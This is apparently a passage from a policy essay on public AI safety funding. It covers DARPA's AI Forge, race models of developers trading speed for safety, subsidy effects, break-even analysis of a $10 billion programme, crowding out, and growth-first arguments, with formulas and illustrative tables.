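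Researchers outside defence see AI Forge as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post that circulated the programme manager's letter to universities, calls the work a crucial step towards this. That is plausible, because an agency that helped to write a challenge is more likely to try the answer than one that first reads about it in a journal. However, the Pentagon has to remain a demanding buyer, and it has already cut its testing office.

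The military also changes what safety means. DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and "intended performance" under attack. In its challenge on groups of AI agents, the groups must still achieve their main mission objectives when an enemy has compromised some of the agents. These definitions protect the operator and the mission but, like the HACMS proofs, do not cover a bystander whom the system harms while working as intended.

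The challenge on continual learning is a clearer case. DARPA holds that the benefits of letting a system learn during operations outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make that learning secure. A regulator might have first asked whether a system that changes after testing should be used at all. Researchers who conclude that it shouldn't would have trouble fitting that answer into a project proposal.

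Eleven of the 13 government sponsors on the forum's website are defence or intelligence bodies. The other two, NSF and CAISI, could widen the definition of safety when the partners revise the challenges. For example, they could require each team to measure how often a system harms people who are not its users. Military commanders would also benefit from this measurement, but hospitals and electricity companies would probably need it more.

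## How subsidies could change developers' spending on safety

Governments support AI developers with safety research, as in AI Forge, and with far larger sums for computing power, as in the EU's gigafactories. Both kinds of support can change developers' own spending on safety, because they affect which developer is ahead and how much a developer gives up by being cautious. These programmes are too new for anyone to have measured this effect, so the best guides so far are mathematical models of technology races.

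### A race between wary teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

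Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

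The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
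|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The models cover knowledge of who is ahead, not of whose system is safe, so neither result is an argument against publishing safety tests.

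This model does not include subsidies, but they would change its parameters. Money for the leader would increase *Δ*, money for the runner-up would reduce it, and money for a newcomer would raise *n*. A government that describes AI as a race for dominance may also raise *e*, if developers come to believe it. Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* also reports that competition can make the race less safe.

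### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Armstrong's teams pay for safety only by losing speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power at a price *r* and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends *X*ₚ units on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it gets

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*).

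*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly results grow with computing power. The most important number is *θ*, the "safety tax". A high *θ* means that a more capable system is much harder to make safe, while a negative *θ* means that better performance makes safety easier.

A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance. Here *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means a probability of 4/5. If *σ* is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and *d* is what a disaster would cost the developer, it maximises

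*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₚ + *X*ₛ).

When the developers are identical, making computing cheaper for all of them improves safety only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. This is because doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* = *β* = 0.5 and the starting probability of avoiding disaster is 80 per cent, doubling raises that probability to about 83 per cent when *θ* = 0.5 but lowers it to about 74 per cent when *θ* = 2. The same subsidised data centre could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on *θ*, which nobody has measured well.

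A small subsidy for one developer usually makes a disaster more likely when the safety tax is substantial, because it intensifies the race. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes. Once rivals cannot realistically compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. Jensen and colleagues caution that this holds only if the prize for winning is fixed. A real company earns more from a better model even when it has no competitors, so it might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

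The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. In one set of calculations, one of two developers was twice as productive at improving performance, and the funder could halve the price of computing for either. When the safety tax was moderately high, it was best to subsidise the stronger developer because this reduced the pressure on the likely winner, but when the tax was very high, it was best to subsidise neither.

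Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can backfire. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising that developer is the better choice when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two developers' beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy may do more harm than good, because the rival responds by cutting corners and the safety-conscious developer can't make up for it.

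These results come from a computer search for each developer's best strategy at many chosen parameter values, so they are not theorems. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a more direct approach, in which the developer gets cheap computing in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Outsiders would need to be able to check that level.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that the winning AI causes a serious accident starts at 20 per cent and halves with every 10 units of safety work. If the leader is ahead by *ℓ* units, spends a share *f* of its lead on safety, and pays *k* units of lead for each unit of safety work, the risk is

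20% × 2^(−*S*/10), where *S* = *fℓ*/*k*.

At first the lead is 10 and safety work costs 1 unit of lead per unit. A government then tries one of three policies.

| Policy | Risk if the leader spends its whole lead on safety | Risk if it spends half | Risk if it spends none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| A subsidy widens the lead to 20 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Research halves the cost of safety work | 5% | 10% | 20% |
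| A subsidy lets the rival catch up | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first column matches Armstrong's model with an enmity of 1, where the leader's safety level equals its lead. In that column, a subsidy for the leader and research for everyone do equally well. But the subsidy works only if the government backs the right company. If it gives 10 units of help to the leader with probability *w*, and otherwise to the runner-up, the average risk is

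5% × *w* + 20% × (1 − *w*).

This is below the original 10 per cent only if *w* is more than two thirds. A foreign government could also respond by subsidising its own company, which would return the lead to 10 and the risk to 10 per cent. A government can fund research that makes safety cheaper without having to guess who will win.

The most worrying case is a developer that doesn't use its lead to work on safety. Neither a longer lead nor cheaper safety work would make its AI safer, and it could even use the savings to go faster. Cheaper safety work also doesn't improve safety when two companies are level, because neither has time to spare.

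Public research can still help in these cases if it produces finished work that developers can use immediately, such as a tested defence or a proof tool that runs in the background. Ten units of finished work would halve every figure in the table, including those in the last column. This is a reason to fund such tools as well as papers on how to build them.

### What a $10 billion programme would have to achieve

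Some research institutes want governments to spend much more on safety. A funder cannot know how much a research programme will reduce risk, but it can calculate how much the programme would have to reduce risk to be worth the money. A 2026 RAND study used this method, called break-even analysis, to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026).

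The calculation is simple. Let *C* be the cost of the programme, *L* the loss from a disaster, *D* the fall in its probability if developers use the results, and *u* the chance that they do. The programme pays for itself if

*u* × *D* × *L* ≥ *C*.

For a programme costing $10 billion, with losses chosen for illustration, the required fall in probability is:

| Loss from the disaster | If developers are certain to use the results | If there is a one in four chance |
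|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points | 40 points |
| $1 trillion | 1 point | 4 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

In the worked example, research that halved the cost of safety work lowered the risk of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, this reduction is worth $50 billion, and the programme breaks even if there is at least a one-in-five chance that developers use the results.

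The method's weakness is that a large enough *L* can justify almost any programme, even one that achieves very little. It is still useful for showing which assumptions a supporter has to defend. *L* may be easier to estimate than *D*. In October 2025, RAND applied similar cost-benefit reasoning to AI risks and described plausible accidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. At the lower end, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent many accidents to cover its cost, for example five that cost $2 billion each.

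Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would produce better estimates of losses, but it would not show how much a research grant reduces the risk, which depends on the research and on the companies that might use it.

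### Public proposals and private budgets

The New Lines Institute (2026) recommends that US agencies coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on "neuro-symbolic" AI for safety-critical uses. These systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, and the institute hopes they will have performance guarantees. The proposed program resembles the European TAILOR network's research on explicit reasoning but would receive more than a hundred times the funding.

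IFP, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, estimates that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, but has $15 million. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with its own high-security computing facilities.

More money alone would not let outsiders check the centre's findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls the centre CAISSI, reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same wire story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Congress could make publication a condition of a larger budget, since it might otherwise pay for good tests whose results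 no outsider sees.

All these sums are small compared with what companies spend. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, and federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year.

| | Amount per year | Share of 2024 private investment |
|---|---|---|
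| Federal non-defence AI research, 2025 | $3.3 billion | 3% |
| A $10 billion programme, if spread over five years | $2 billion | 1.8% |
| New Lines Institute proposal | $300 million | 0.3% |
| IFP's budget for CAISI | $84 million | 0.08% |

This comparison may understate the proposals' significance, because most private investment has nothing to do with safety. Comparing them with developers' own safety budgets would be fairer, but the investment figures do not separate those out, and companies could reasonably disagree about what counts as safety spending. If developers spent 2 per cent of the total on safety, a $2 billion programme would almost double that amount. The programme would also be large compared with public spending on trustworthy AI. If trustworthy AI received the same share of the whole federal AI budget as FAS found at NSF, 10 to 15 per cent, the government would be spending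 about $330 million to $500 million a year on it.

Developers' decisions about their computing power may matter more than any grant. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent under pessimistic assumptions, and from 25 to 14 per cent under milder ones, without delaying any new capability. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody knows. But the race models leave out this option. A developer may be able to do more safety research without giving up its lead if it can serve fewer customers for a while.

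### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and understanding why a model fails can show how to improve it. Publicly funded safety research could therefore speed up the race between AI developers, even though it is meant to make that race safer.

In the worked example, if a published method speeds up every company equally, the lead stays the same and the cheaper safety work still helps. But a company that is behind often gains more from published work than the leader does. If the research halves the cost of safety but also shrinks the lead from 10 to 5, the leader can still do only 10 units of safety work, so the risk stays at 10 per cent and the benefit is lost. Similarly, in Gan's model, committing resources to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside "unless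 safety work also advances capability".

Funders can partly avoid the problem by choosing projects that have little effect on performance. NSF did this when it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly through better accuracy. However, companies have less reason to adopt such work. Without outside pressure, they will adopt research that improves their products, but they may not use a test that finds a model's dangerous errors unless a regulator or customer demands it. A sensible funder would probably pay for both kinds of research and monitor the product-improving kind more closely.

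### Crowding out and unused results

Public money may also replace private money. If developers cut their own safety spending by 40 cents for every public dollar, a $10 billion programme adds only $6 billion of research. If the benefit falls in proportion, the loss the programme could prevent must be two thirds larger for it to break even.

Supporters reply that the market underfunds this work. CNAS (2025), a US defence think tank, argues that federal funding should go to the kinds of research that commercial incentives will leave short of money. ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, points to the National Institutes of Health, whose grants increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The example is encouraging but not a close match, because drug companies rely on basic biology that they would rarely pay for themselves, whereas AI developers already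 do some safety research. As with AI Forge's challenges, public money is least likely to replace private money where developers have a reason to avoid the work.

A more serious possibility is that developers will ignore the results. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said that the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations) that companies' voluntary commitments are a start, but that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

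This objection is strong against a programme that only funds research. The break-even formula multiplies everything else by *u*, so a method that nobody uses is worth nothing, however good it is. That is also a reason to spend some of the money on raising *u*. A government can buy only systems that pass a published test, make passing it a condition of subsidised computing, or ask insurers to take it into account. All three require the research to be done first.

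### Growth first

Atkinson's think tank, ITIF, wants governments to put growth and competitiveness before missions. His complaint about invented missions could apply to safety too, because "trustworthy AI" can mean almost anything and officials could attach the phrase to projects they already wanted to fund. A growing economy can also pay for safety research later, and the European Commission's argument for building AI at home supports putting competitiveness first.

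The race models give this view some support, since a country whose company is far ahead has more room for caution. But this support depends on the company using that room, and growth policies rarely require it to. Industry-wide subsidies also tend to help several competitors at once, which doesn't widen the leader's margin.

Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) challenges the idea that safety and growth compete. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex systems. In his view, the important measure for a country is then its total benefit from AI over many years, after subtracting the losses from accidents.

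Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately, gains 100 a year and loses 40 a year to accidents. Another starts two years later and gains the same 100 a year, but loses only 20 because it has prepared. After *T* years, the first country's total net gain is 60*T* and the second's is 80(*T* − 2), so the second catches up after eight years and then stays ahead. If the first country lost only 25 a year, catching up would take 32 years. These numbers are invented. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, and they assume that preparation reduces losses.

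The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* describes how American investigators published what they learned from air crashes, and how pilots could report near misses without fear of punishment. Foreign airlines then adopted American safety standards because insurers and business partners demanded them, so the standards became an export. AI developers could benefit in the same way if their customers' insurers asked for comparable evidence.

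Jackson's argument supports different spending from what New Lines wants. He thinks lasting advantage depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them, so he would spend much of the money preparing firms, infrastructure and local governments for accidents. That could limit the damage from an unsafe model without making the model any safer. He also doesn't consider how the benefits and harms are distributed, so a country could come out well ahead on his measure even if its accidents harmed people who had gained nothing from AI.
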